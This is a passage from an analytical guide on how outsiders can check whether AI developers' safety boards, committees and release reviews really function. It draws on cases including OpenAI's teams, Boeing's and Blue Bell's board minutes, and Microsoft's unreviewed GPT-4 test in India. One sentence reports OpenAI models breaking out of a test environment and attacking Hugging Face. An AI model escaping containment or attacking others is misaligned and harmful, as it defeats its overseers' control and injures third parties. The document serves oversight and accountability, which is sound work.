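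On this evidence, "reorganised" is a safer word than "dissolved", but the later *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the company, lists Preparedness as one of four dissolved teams. A change of leader alone would not have proved that the team was dissolved, since it had survived one before. In 2024 OpenAI moved the team's founding head, Aleksander Mądry, to another research job, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, and the team continued.

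An outsider who hears that a team's work has "moved" could ask the company who now owns it, how many of the same people still do it, and what they have published or decided since. For Preparedness, the answers include a named executive and at least one decision. The named new owners of AGI Readiness's work were the chief economist and the Mission Alignment team, which has since closed.

### Advice that came too late or went unheeded

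OpenAI's well-being council was apparently working but still failed to change the company's mind. When OpenAI introduced the council's eight members on 14 October 2025, the council had met once, to get to know the product teams, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. OpenAI had consulted many of the experts informally before then.

Within hours of the council's launch, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults, which surprised his staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the council's members unanimously warned against it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would get around the age checks, according to the summary in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one stage, OpenAI's age-check system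 was mistaking about 12% of underage users for adults.

OpenAI kept working on the feature. It had never promised to obey the council, and had stated in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in early March 2026, citing other priorities, technical problems and internal concerns, but insisted that the feature was still coming. The council's warning may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI's stated reasons don't mention it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had second thoughts because of its advisers or was simply behind schedule.

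### How long outsiders had to wait

| What outsiders learned | Who made it public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google had ended its council | Google | None |
| AGI Readiness was ending | Its leader | Days at most |
| Axon had bypassed its board | A board member, to Reuters | Three days |
| Preparedness had been broken up or reorganised | Financial Times | Two to three weeks |
| Mission Alignment had ended | Platformer | Some weeks |
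| OpenAI's council had opposed erotic content | Wall Street Journal | Up to five months |
| Superalignment lacked its computing power | Leike, then Kahn's sources | Ten months from the promise |
| Axon's old board had vanished from its website | The Markup | Up to fifteen months |

When a company dissolved a board or team, the news came out within weeks, because people change jobs when a team closes and some post about it. Neglect took far longer to surface, because a team without resources, or a council whose advice nobody takes, looks the same on a company's website as a healthy one. In most of these cases, the news came from an insider or from a reporter with inside sources. The exception is The Markup's discovery, which anyone could have made by looking at Axon's website.

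### Signs visible from outside

By September 2023, mentions of Axon's old board seemed to have disappeared from the company's site, along with the board's reports. Their old address led to Smith's letter about pausing the drones. Pages also vanish when a company redesigns its website, so an outsider should look for the same documents at a new address and in a web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The Policing Project at New York University hosted the old board's work, and Axon could not delete it from there. Google handled this better, since anyone who opens its 2019 announcement sees the cancellation first.

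The *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its nonprofit's mission when it restructured. The change may reflect the company's priorities, but it is poor evidence that any particular governance body has stopped working, since the Safety and Security Committee survived the same restructuring.

Departures close together are more worrying, especially when the people leaving did similar work. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Two years later the head of safety and the head of ethics left soon after one another. But OpenAI was losing people across the company in 2026. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left by August, and one senior manager stepped down that summer because of a chronic illness. Before attributing departures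 to a retreat from safety, an outsider should compare the departure rate on safety teams with the rate across the company, and check whether the company hired replacements.

An unfilled post can also raise a false alarm when the deadline for filling it has not passed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with two state attorneys general that within a year its nonprofit would have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, listed the vacancy as a warning sign. The coalition was right that the seat was empty, but OpenAI still had about two months to fill it. Christiano took the seat on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline.

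The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company. Such staff could exist without appearing on a website. But the coalition did find several hires for grant-making and general operations, so the lack of visible oversight staff is stronger evidence that there were none than it would be at an organisation that never publicised its hiring.

Outsiders can easily check whether a document is late if the company set a date for it. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year and update it if necessary. In September 2026, the latest version was seventeen months old. Its age alone is weak evidence of a missed review, because a review can end with no changes. But the framework also did not reflect the restructuring, which had made the Safety and Security Committee a committee of the nonprofit. Even a cursory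 review after October 2025 should have caught that. OpenAI did announce in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, after its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Money and computing power are the hardest of these to see from outside, although they probably matter most. Outsiders could have checked the Superalignment pledge better if OpenAI had stated a yearly amount, named the team that would receive it, and agreed to report what the team used. Without those details, even six sources inside or close to the company could establish only that the team got far less than it had expected.

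## Meeting records and board papers

Minutes are the official record of a meeting, and board papers are the reports and slides that members receive. Together they are the most direct evidence of whether a safety governance body meets, what its members know and what they decide. AI developers don't normally publish them. If OpenAI's directors ever discussed the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power, the minutes might have settled what Kahn's six sources could not.

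### What minutes contain and leave out

Minutes usually give the date, the people present, the subjects discussed, the documents members received and any decisions. Company lawyers commonly advise the secretary to note that members discussed a subject without recording who said what, because an opposing lawyer may use the minutes in court. An entry such as "the committee received a report on the new model and asked questions" could therefore describe two hours of argument or a few routine questions. Lawyers also recommend marking legal advice in the minutes so that the company can redact it later.

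After the Boeing decision discussed below, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) reminded directors to document their oversight of safety in a form that the company can show to shareholders. That advice should produce fuller and better records, but the secretary will be writing them with a future judge in mind, so outsiders should read minutes as the company's account of itself.

### Signs of a working committee

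Even brief minutes can help a reader distinguish a working committee from a ceremonial one. A working committee meets on dates fixed well in advance, rather than when management calls it, as a ceremonial one tends to. Members of a working committee get the test results several days before the meeting, in time to find the weak points. They also ask for things that management did not offer, and the minutes of a later meeting show whether they got them.

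Recorded dissent also suggests that members think for themselves. The 8–4 vote on Axon's ethics board, for example, is hard to explain otherwise. A long run of unanimous votes is less informative, because many chairs settle disagreements before the vote.

Follow-up may be the best sign that a committee functions. If it orders a safeguard in March, the minutes should name the person responsible and the deadline, and the next meeting's minutes should report on progress. An outsider can compare both sets of minutes with the engineering records.

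### Who can demand the records

Shareholders in a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large US companies are, can use a books-and-records demand to inspect minutes and board papers under Section 220 of the state's corporation law. They must act in good faith and have a proper purpose (Wolters Kluwer, 2025). Investigating suspected mismanagement can qualify, but general curiosity about AI safety would not. Shareholders often use the records to prepare a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf.

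Opponents in a lawsuit can get much more through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. These can include emails, text messages and private diaries. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath in depositions before trial.

Regulators and prosecutors can also demand documents, but they may wait a long time for one they don't know about. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes text messages in which Boeing's chief technical pilot admitted that he had "unknowingly" lied to regulators about the 737 MAX airliner. Boeing gave the messages to the Department of Justice in February 2019, but the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator he had misled, did not receive them until October.

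### Blue Bell's minutes

Two Delaware cases show how much a shareholder can learn from what is missing from board records. In early 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell had an outbreak of listeria bacteria in its factories. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, requested the company's books and records, then sued its directors, accusing them of never setting up a system to oversee food safety.

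Blue Bell's managers had plenty of warning about listeria. An outside laboratory reported positive tests from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014, and the company had ten positive tests that year. The minutes of the board's 29 January meeting don't mention the tests, and neither do the February and March minutes. In April the directors "briefly" discussed operations at two plants and heard about a good report from a Texas environmental agency. In September a vice president told them that an outside sanitation audit "went well". According to Marchand, the directors first discussed the listeria problem on 25 February 2015, two days after the first recall.

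The lower court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, hired outside auditors and gave its directors regular reports on operations, so the judge thought Marchand was complaining about a system that had worked badly. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed, and Strine (2019) wrote for the court in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that those arrangements belonged to management. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court inferred from these gaps that the directors had made no good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risk.

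The judges sent the case back so that Marchand could try to prove his claim through discovery. They did not find the directors liable. At that early stage, they had to accept his specific allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour.

The judges also examined only whether directors had tried to create an oversight system, not how well it worked. Strine pointed out that such suits usually fail when a company has a relevant committee or regular reports to the board. In one earlier case, a bank had paid $50 million in fines, but the suit against its directors failed because they had set up compliance procedures. An AI developer with a board safety committee and a regular slot on the agenda would therefore have a good chance of defeating a claim like Marchand's even if managers had given the committee misleading reports, so a court's refusal to hold directors liable is weak evidence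 that their committee worked.

### Boeing's missing minutes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly forced the plane's nose down. Shareholders made many books-and-records requests and then sued Boeing's directors. Their complaint drew on minutes, agendas, slides and emails.

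Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The Audit Committee oversaw risk in general, but the complaint alleged that it never discussed the 737 MAX's safety from the start of development until regulators grounded the plane. Boeing also had an internal Safety Review Board, but middle managers ran it and it had no way of reporting to the directors. An outsider could have confirmed that the review board existed without learning whether its warnings reached anyone with the power to ground a plane.

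Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about the Indonesian crash a week after it happened, assuring them that the fleet was safe. The directors held their first call about it on 23 November, 25 days after the crash. Attendance was optional and there are no minutes, although management's talking points survived. At a two-day meeting in December, the directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. On 25 February 2019, thirteen days before the second plane crashed, they decided to put off any investigation of their own.

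The records also contradicted the company's public account of its board. David Calhoun, then the lead director, told newspapers that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. No minutes or agenda from November 2018 to March 2019 mention a discussion of grounding. In recounting the facts from the complaint and its documents, Zurn, the judge, described Calhoun's statements as false. An outsider with only the interviews would have thought the directors had done their job.

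After the second crash, the same records began to look quite different:

| | Before April 2019 | From April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for airplane safety | None | A temporary committee in April, then a permanent one in August |
| Time on the 737 MAX | A share of a few five-minute items in December 2018 | About two and a quarter hours in April |
| Requests for information | None; the chief executive chose what to send | The temporary committee formally asked about the crashes in May |
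| Employees' safety complaints | No route to the board | A new safety organisation from September |

Under the new arrangements, the temporary committee held eighteen fact-finding sessions with experts, but its chairman was the only director present at more than half of them. Only the attendance records could reveal this weakness.

Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to go ahead in September 2021. As in *Marchand*, the absence of records counted against them. The court thought it reasonable to infer that evidence in the directors' favour "does not exist" if the company's document production contained none, according to Weil Gotshal's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). The judge also relied on emails from shortly after the second crash, in which one director proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality and reminded Calhoun that another company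 on whose board they had both served began every meeting with product safety. Zurn took this as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

This was also a ruling on allegations, and it did not decide whether the directors were liable. The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and the claim over Muilenburg's retirement pay. The directors later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

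Outsiders should be careful about treating missing records as evidence, as the court did. The judge could assume that Boeing would produce any document that helped its directors, because it had every reason to. A journalist who finds no minutes on an AI developer's website can't assume that the developer would have published them if they were favorable. The length of the gap also matters, because secretaries often leave individual questions out of minutes, but a year of minutes that never mention a company's main danger is difficult to explain innocently.

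Both sets of records also became public too late to prevent harm. The Blue Bell ruling came more than four years after the outbreak and the Boeing ruling almost three years after the first crash.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

By the time of the Boeing case, Delaware's courts had steadily widened inspection beyond formal papers, and shareholders could often see emails, texts and other informal documents, some of them many years old, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). The courts had also made it easier for shareholders to show a proper purpose.

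Delaware's legislature reversed much of this on 25 March 2025. "Books and records" now means a fixed list of formal documents, and the change applies retroactively except to demands made, or cases pending or completed, by 17 February 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The list still includes board and committee minutes, records of board and committee actions, and the materials directors received in connection with those actions, according to Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21*.

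Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records?* (2025) explains that a court can order a company to produce anything other than formal records, such as board minutes, in only two situations. One is when the company lacks those formal records. This gives companies a reason to keep minutes, since without them they may have to produce other papers.

Marchand could probably have obtained the same minutes under the new rules. Boeing's shareholders would have had more trouble getting the directors' emails, which were important evidence of what the directors knew. Under the wording on board materials, an AI company might argue that a briefing on a dangerous model isn't on the list if directors merely "note" it and take no action.

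Shareholders who do get the records may be unable to share them. Zeberkiewicz, who helped draft the amendments, and Mammarella (2025) write that a company can impose reasonable restrictions on how shareholders use and distribute the records. Goodwin adds that the company may also black out irrelevant passages. The company can also require that any later lawsuit treat the documents as part of the complaint, so that the judge can read in full any document the shareholder quotes selectively.

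Most members of the public have no route to these records because they own no shares. While a developer is private, founders, employees and large investors own most of its shares, and they seldom want to quarrel with it publicly. A public share offering, such as the one Anthropic filed for in October 2026, lets anyone buy shares, but a new shareholder would still need a proper purpose to inspect the records.

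Shareholders may also be unable to inspect the records of some of the bodies that outsiders most want to examine. A shareholder's demand for records covers those of the company's own board and its committees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate legal entity, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. As with Boeing's Safety Review Board, a shareholder would probably see the work of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only if someone had attached it to the papers for a board decision.

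### What Musk's lawsuit made public

A lawsuit can get around some of these limits. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The trial, which began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, produced evidence about OpenAI's board that does not appear on the company's web pages or in its governance documents.

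When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, they explained the decision to the public only in general terms. The co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the board a memo that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, said in video testimony that the board's concerns included "his resistance of board oversight". The memo and testimony are direct evidence of whether OpenAI's directors were informed, which outsiders could not have judged from a list of their names.

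Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he regretted what he called "misunderstandings", though he agreed that trust had broken down, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Sutskever had regretted his role in the firing and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed. The memo is good evidence of what the directors had been told, but weaker evidence that everything in it was true.

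Musk's lawyers also used private papers, including entries from Brockman's diary and texts exchanged while the board was removing Altman. In one entry shown to the jury, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that the lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman held a stake, such as the fusion firm Helion, whose board he had chaired until recently. An outsider would want to know whether OpenAI's directors had reviewed those dealings and whether Altman had left the room for the discussion. Other testimony concerned the release of GPT-4 Turbo and the work of the Safety and Security Committee.

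OpenAI won the case. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. KTVU reported that the verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, and that Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors or resisted their oversight.

Outsiders can't count on such evidence. Obtaining it took a lawsuit by a very rich opponent with a personal stake in OpenAI's history, and the documents became public because they helped one side or the other. The lawyers were arguing over promises to a donor, so they had little reason to show the jury a full year of committee minutes, which would have been more useful than Brockman's diary for judging the company's oversight.

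### Invented minutes

Minutes are also easy to make up. In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name Deepdelver accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies pass security audits, of giving its customers invented evidence. In *Delve*, Deepdelver (2026) claims to work for one of those customers and to have compared notes with others. Most of the accusations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant examines a company's security controls.

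According to Deepdelver, Delve's sales staff promised that customers would not need to hold the board meetings that rival services asked for. The platform then offered them ready-made minutes, which they could accept unchanged. Deepdelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that the audit firms signed them. If so, an outside auditor's approval would not have protected against false minutes.

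Delve rejects most of this. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, blames a "malicious attack" by someone who bought the service under false pretences and stole data, and says the posts mix fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. But he also apologised to customers, offered them free new audits, and promised to remove audit firms that did not meet Delve's standards. Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* that technology firms were distancing themselves from the company.

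The wider accusation of fraud is unproven, since it rests on an anonymous account and leaked files. The part about board meetings is better supported. Kaushik lists board meetings among the platform's templates and says Delve is now making it "unambiguously clear" that these are "starting points only". Both sides therefore agree that customers could get ready-made text for a board meeting, but they disagree about whether Delve meant customers to use it unedited.

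An AI developer could quickly fabricate plausible minutes without outside help. It would be much harder to invent everything else that surrounds a real meeting, such as the invitation, the papers sent beforehand, the emails about who can't come and the work that people did afterwards. Boeing's call of 23 November 2018 has no minutes, but Muilenburg's invitation and the talking points are better evidence that it took place than minutes alone would be.

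## Decisions and audit trails: tracing a release back to the body that approved it

A company can invent its own minutes, but it can't easily hide the models it has released to the public. So the basic test of a board that is supposed to review every model is to list the releases first, then look for a review dated before each one.

An outsider who starts with the list of released models and looks for each one in the board's file can find releases that the board never reviewed. Starting with the file would miss them, because a model that never went to the board left no record there, and every review in the file may still be complete. For the same reason, an accountant who suspects a company of leaving bills out of its books starts with the deliveries at the warehouse.

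Tracing a release back to its approval won't show whether the company obeyed the board. In the hypothetical Model Safety Board example, it would find the March meeting but miss the engineers' delay in switching on the misuse monitor. To find the delay, an auditor has to follow the board's instruction forward into the engineering log. But forward tracing would miss any model the board never saw, so an auditor needs to trace in both directions.

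### Finding every release

A list of releases built from press announcements will have gaps. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 for five weeks before the companies confirmed it, Fortune (2023) reported. Until then, an outsider would not have known to ask for a review of GPT-4. Developers can also try a model in one country, supply it to a partner under another name, or change a model without renaming it. The board's rules determine whether each of these counts as a release, so outsiders need to see the rules too.

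Unannounced tests sometimes leave public traces, which outsiders can look for on support sites, in developer documentation and on partners' product pages. On 23 November 2022, more than two months before Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot, someone complained on the company's support site about "rude" replies from a bot called Sidney. Digital Trends reported that Microsoft had apparently been testing the chatbot in India and Indonesia. But the complaint showed only that a chatbot was running, and the later dispute was about which model it used.

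### The Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Any model that crossed a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on needed the board's review before its "first release or downstream deployment". The companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them on "several frontier models, including GPT-4". For each review, staff prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

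GPT-4's use in Bing should therefore have produced two files, one for the joint board and one for Microsoft's own review, both created before any member of the public talked to the model.

On 4 June 2024 The New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that contradicted this. In the NZ Herald's version, Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the safety board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

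Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" to the safety board had approved it.

Many readers would have believed Microsoft, because Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him and had no document to show. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published the same day, noted that this was his only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. It called the group's charges thin.

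Sources disagree about when Microsoft admitted that it had tested GPT-4 in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the admission after an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026. But two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), had already written to Sam Altman on 8 August 2024 that Microsoft had first denied the test and then reversed itself. Microsoft must therefore have changed its account between 4 June and 8 August 2024. Their footnote for the reversal cites the original New York Times article, which suggests that the newspaper updated its story. Microsoft may have confirmed the test a second time in 2026.

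| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Microsoft and OpenAI set up the joint board's processes |
| 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval |
| 23 November 2022 | A user complains about the test chatbot on Microsoft's support site |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches the Bing chatbot without naming the model |
| March 2023 | The companies confirm that it runs on GPT-4 |
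| 26 October 2023 | Microsoft states that the joint board has reviewed GPT-4 |
| 4 June 2024 | Kokotajlo's account appears, and Microsoft denies it |
| By 8 August 2024 | Microsoft has reversed its denial |

Microsoft's October 2023 statement may still have been literally true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India but before the worldwide launch. But readers would naturally have assumed that the review came before any public use, since the statement said that reviews took place before a first release. A review date next to the model's name would have removed the ambiguity.

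Microsoft had been equally evasive in February 2023, when it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020" without saying which model the tests were using two years later. The June 2024 denial, by contrast, was specific and wrong.

Shaw also mentioned a "predecessor" to the joint board, but Microsoft had previously dated the board's processes to 2021, so it is unclear what earlier body was still approving models in early 2023. Perhaps the companies renamed an existing group and kept its procedures. Without a dated charter, outsiders can't be sure which body approved GPT-4, let alone who its members were.

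### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's own directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an independent director learned about the test in India from an employee after a board meeting, which Altman had attended without mentioning the test. Madhyamam names the director as Tasha McCauley and quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

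*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the board had approved only one. A director who asked for three dated approvals would have discovered this at once.

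Toner said publicly in May 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. OpenAI replied in Fortune (2024) that an independent review had found that the directors didn't fire Altman over product safety concerns. That may be right, but it concerns the directors' motives and doesn't show how many enhancements the joint board had approved.

It is also unclear how much each company is to blame for the Indian test. Madhyamam, following The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, some people at OpenAI knew about the test in advance, and a joint board could not stop one of its two parent companies from acting alone.

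Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for much of what an outsider would need to investigate further: a list of every time a product had bypassed safety procedures, a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto, and the capability threshold that triggered a review by the Deployment Safety Board. Outsiders can't tell which releases should have a review without knowing that threshold.

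### GPT-4 Turbo

The missing threshold became important with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Windows Central's summary mentions a screenshot, apparently from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In it, Altman reportedly said the company's legal team had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the joint board. OpenAI's top lawyer denied this.

Murati also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had heard GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, and that she sent it to the board anyway. The court played her recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her more general complaint that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023, so she was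 not simply siding with the directors who fired him.

Altman's denial at the trial was about his dealings with the board of directors, so it doesn't settle what he told Murati about the joint safety board. An honest mistake about the legal team's view is possible. The lawyer's denial makes it harder to believe that the legal team had granted an exemption.

If Murati's account is right, an outsider who checked the joint board's files on GPT-4 Turbo would have found a review and been satisfied. The files would not have shown that the model nearly went without one, or that the review happened because one executive insisted. To find near misses, an auditor should also ask for every exemption request, including unsuccessful ones, and for the legal advice behind any the company granted.

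The existence of a review also doesn't show that the review was good. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Toner testified at the same trial that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This is faint praise, but it suggests that the board was doing some work and improving at it.

### Reading a record of refusals

A refusal is good evidence that a safety governance body has some power, because a company rarely wants to delay a product. A long run of approvals is much weaker evidence that the body has none. It would fit Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, but it would also fit a careful board that received mostly safe models.

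Suppose a board objects to 10% of the releases it reviews, and that each review is independent of the others. The chance that it raises no objection in twelve reviews is 0.9^12, or 28%. A board that approves everything is certain to raise none, so twelve approvals in a row are about three and a half times as likely from that board as from the first. This should make an outsider somewhat more suspicious, but it is far from proof. The first board's chance of raising no objection falls below 5% only after 29 reviews, and few developers release that many major models in a year.

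A record with no objections is more informative when the board claims to be strict. A board that objects to 30% of releases would have a 1.4% chance of approving twelve in a row.

Developers can also withdraw plans before anyone refuses them. A company might consider 100 releases, 30 of which its board would reject. If staff expect those rejections and drop 27 of the 30 early, the board would see 73 plans and reject three, a refusal rate of about 4%. The board would have prevented 30 bad releases, yet it would look more lenient than one that rejects 10% of plans. It would also have about a 60% chance of raising no objection in twelve reviews.

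A high refusal rate can also mislead. Managers who want a board to look powerful could send it a few hopeless proposals to reject, or the board might object to small matters and let the dangerous ones through. An outsider should therefore ask what the company gave up because of each refusal.

Toner learned only that the joint board hadn't approved the two enhancements to GPT-4. The board may have refused them, which would be evidence that it could say no, or it may not have reached a decision yet. A useful record would therefore separate refusals from delays, requests for more tests and approvals with conditions. It would also include plans that the company withdrew after submitting them. Plans that staff abandoned before submission will rarely appear in any board's file, though former employees may remember them.

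### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a much better public record of this kind, although it rules on content, not on AI models. The board publishes its rulings with reasons, including those that overturn Meta's decisions. It also makes recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta doesn't have to follow these recommendations but must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

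The board then tracks how Meta responds to its recommendations. It separates those that published information shows Meta has carried out from those that Meta only reports having carried out. Outsiders can therefore trace what followed from a decision and see where they are relying on the company's word.

The board's rate of overturning Meta's decisions isn't comparable to the rate at which a model safety board refuses releases. It chooses a small number of difficult or important cases from a huge pool of appeals, so it is likely to disagree with Meta often, while a model safety board that reviews every release doesn't select its cases.

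Outsiders can check compliance with content moderation decisions more easily than compliance with AI safety decisions. If the Oversight Board orders Meta to restore a post, anyone can look for it. Publishing the details could be dangerous when a safety board orders a developer to fix a weakness that helps people make weapons. But the developer could still publish a line for each review without helping an attacker, giving the model, the date, the outcome, the number of conditions and the date on which it met the last one.

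### What a good audit trail contains

An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets someone else reconstruct who decided what, when, and on what information. For the release of an AI model, it needs five records, and each should refer to the one before.

| Link | What the record should contain | What an auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The exact model version, the date, the failures as well as the passes | Did the company release this version or a later one? |
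| Recommendation | The author, the advice, any disagreement | Does the advice mention the failures? |
| Decision | The people who decided, what they had read, the time of the decision | Did they decide before the release, and did they have the full results? |
| Conditions | Each required safeguard, the person responsible, the deadline | Does the engineering log show the safeguard working by then? |
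| Release | The version, the date, the countries and customers | Does this match what the decision allowed? |

OpenAI's original plan for its Preparedness team had most of these links. As The Edge Singapore described it, the team would send a monthly report to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board of directors. Altman and his leadership team would decide on a release, and the board could reverse their decision. The plan should have produced twelve reports a year, so an auditor could have started by counting them.

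The model version is easy to overlook, but it matters because developers keep changing a model during testing, and a safety report on one version may not hold for the next. Warren and Trahan describe the model that Microsoft used in India as "an early version of GPT-4", so even a thorough review of the final model would not have covered the version Indian users were talking to.

An audit trail with its dates in the right order can still fail to show that testing was rushed. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework, and the Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The trail for GPT-4o could have all five links in the correct order, but to show this problem it would also have to record how much time the testers had asked for and how much they got.

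Companies also need to publish enough of their procedure for outsiders to know which steps should connect a release to its approval. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a chapter on how the company makes release decisions for AI systems and models. An auditor could turn such a chapter into a checklist and check actual releases against it, starting with the least publicised ones.

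An audit trail is most convincing when different people keep its parts. A safety team that wanted to hide a late review could change the date on its own report, but it would have a harder time changing the cloud provider's records of when customers began using the model, or an outside tester's copy of the results.

### How many releases to check

An auditor who can't examine every release can check a random sample. Suppose the auditor checks *n* releases and finds a proper review for all of them. If a share *p* of all releases had no review, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest share of missing reviews that the sample has not ruled out at the usual 95% level of confidence:

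*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Releases checked, none missing a review | Share of missing reviews still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten clean checks are compatible with a company that skips the review for one release in four. The auditor needs 59 clean checks to lower that rate to one in 20.

The formula assumes a very large number of releases, so it overstates the share of reviews that could be missing when a developer has only a few. If a company made 20 releases and the auditor checked 10 at random and found no missing reviews, the auditor could rule out four or more missing reviews at the same level of confidence, but up to three (15%) could still be missing. With so few releases, checking all 20 would make more sense.

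The auditor must also choose the sample, and choose it at random. If the company picks the ten releases, it will pick ones with good paperwork, and the calculation will be invalid. Even a random sample can't include a release that isn't on the list. In early 2023 an auditor could have checked every model Microsoft had announced, found a review for each, and still missed the test in India.

Even a small share of missing reviews may be unacceptable if they are the most important ones. A company is most tempted to skip a review when it is rushing to release a powerful model, and a random sample is no more likely to include that model than a minor update. An auditor should therefore check all the most capable models and a sample of the rest.

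### Logs that expose later changes

Someone can rewrite an ordinary log after an accident, but a hash-chained log makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint.

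Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is an example with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: model fails cyberattack test | None | a41f |
| 2 | 10 March: board approves release if misuse monitor is on | a41f | 8c02 |
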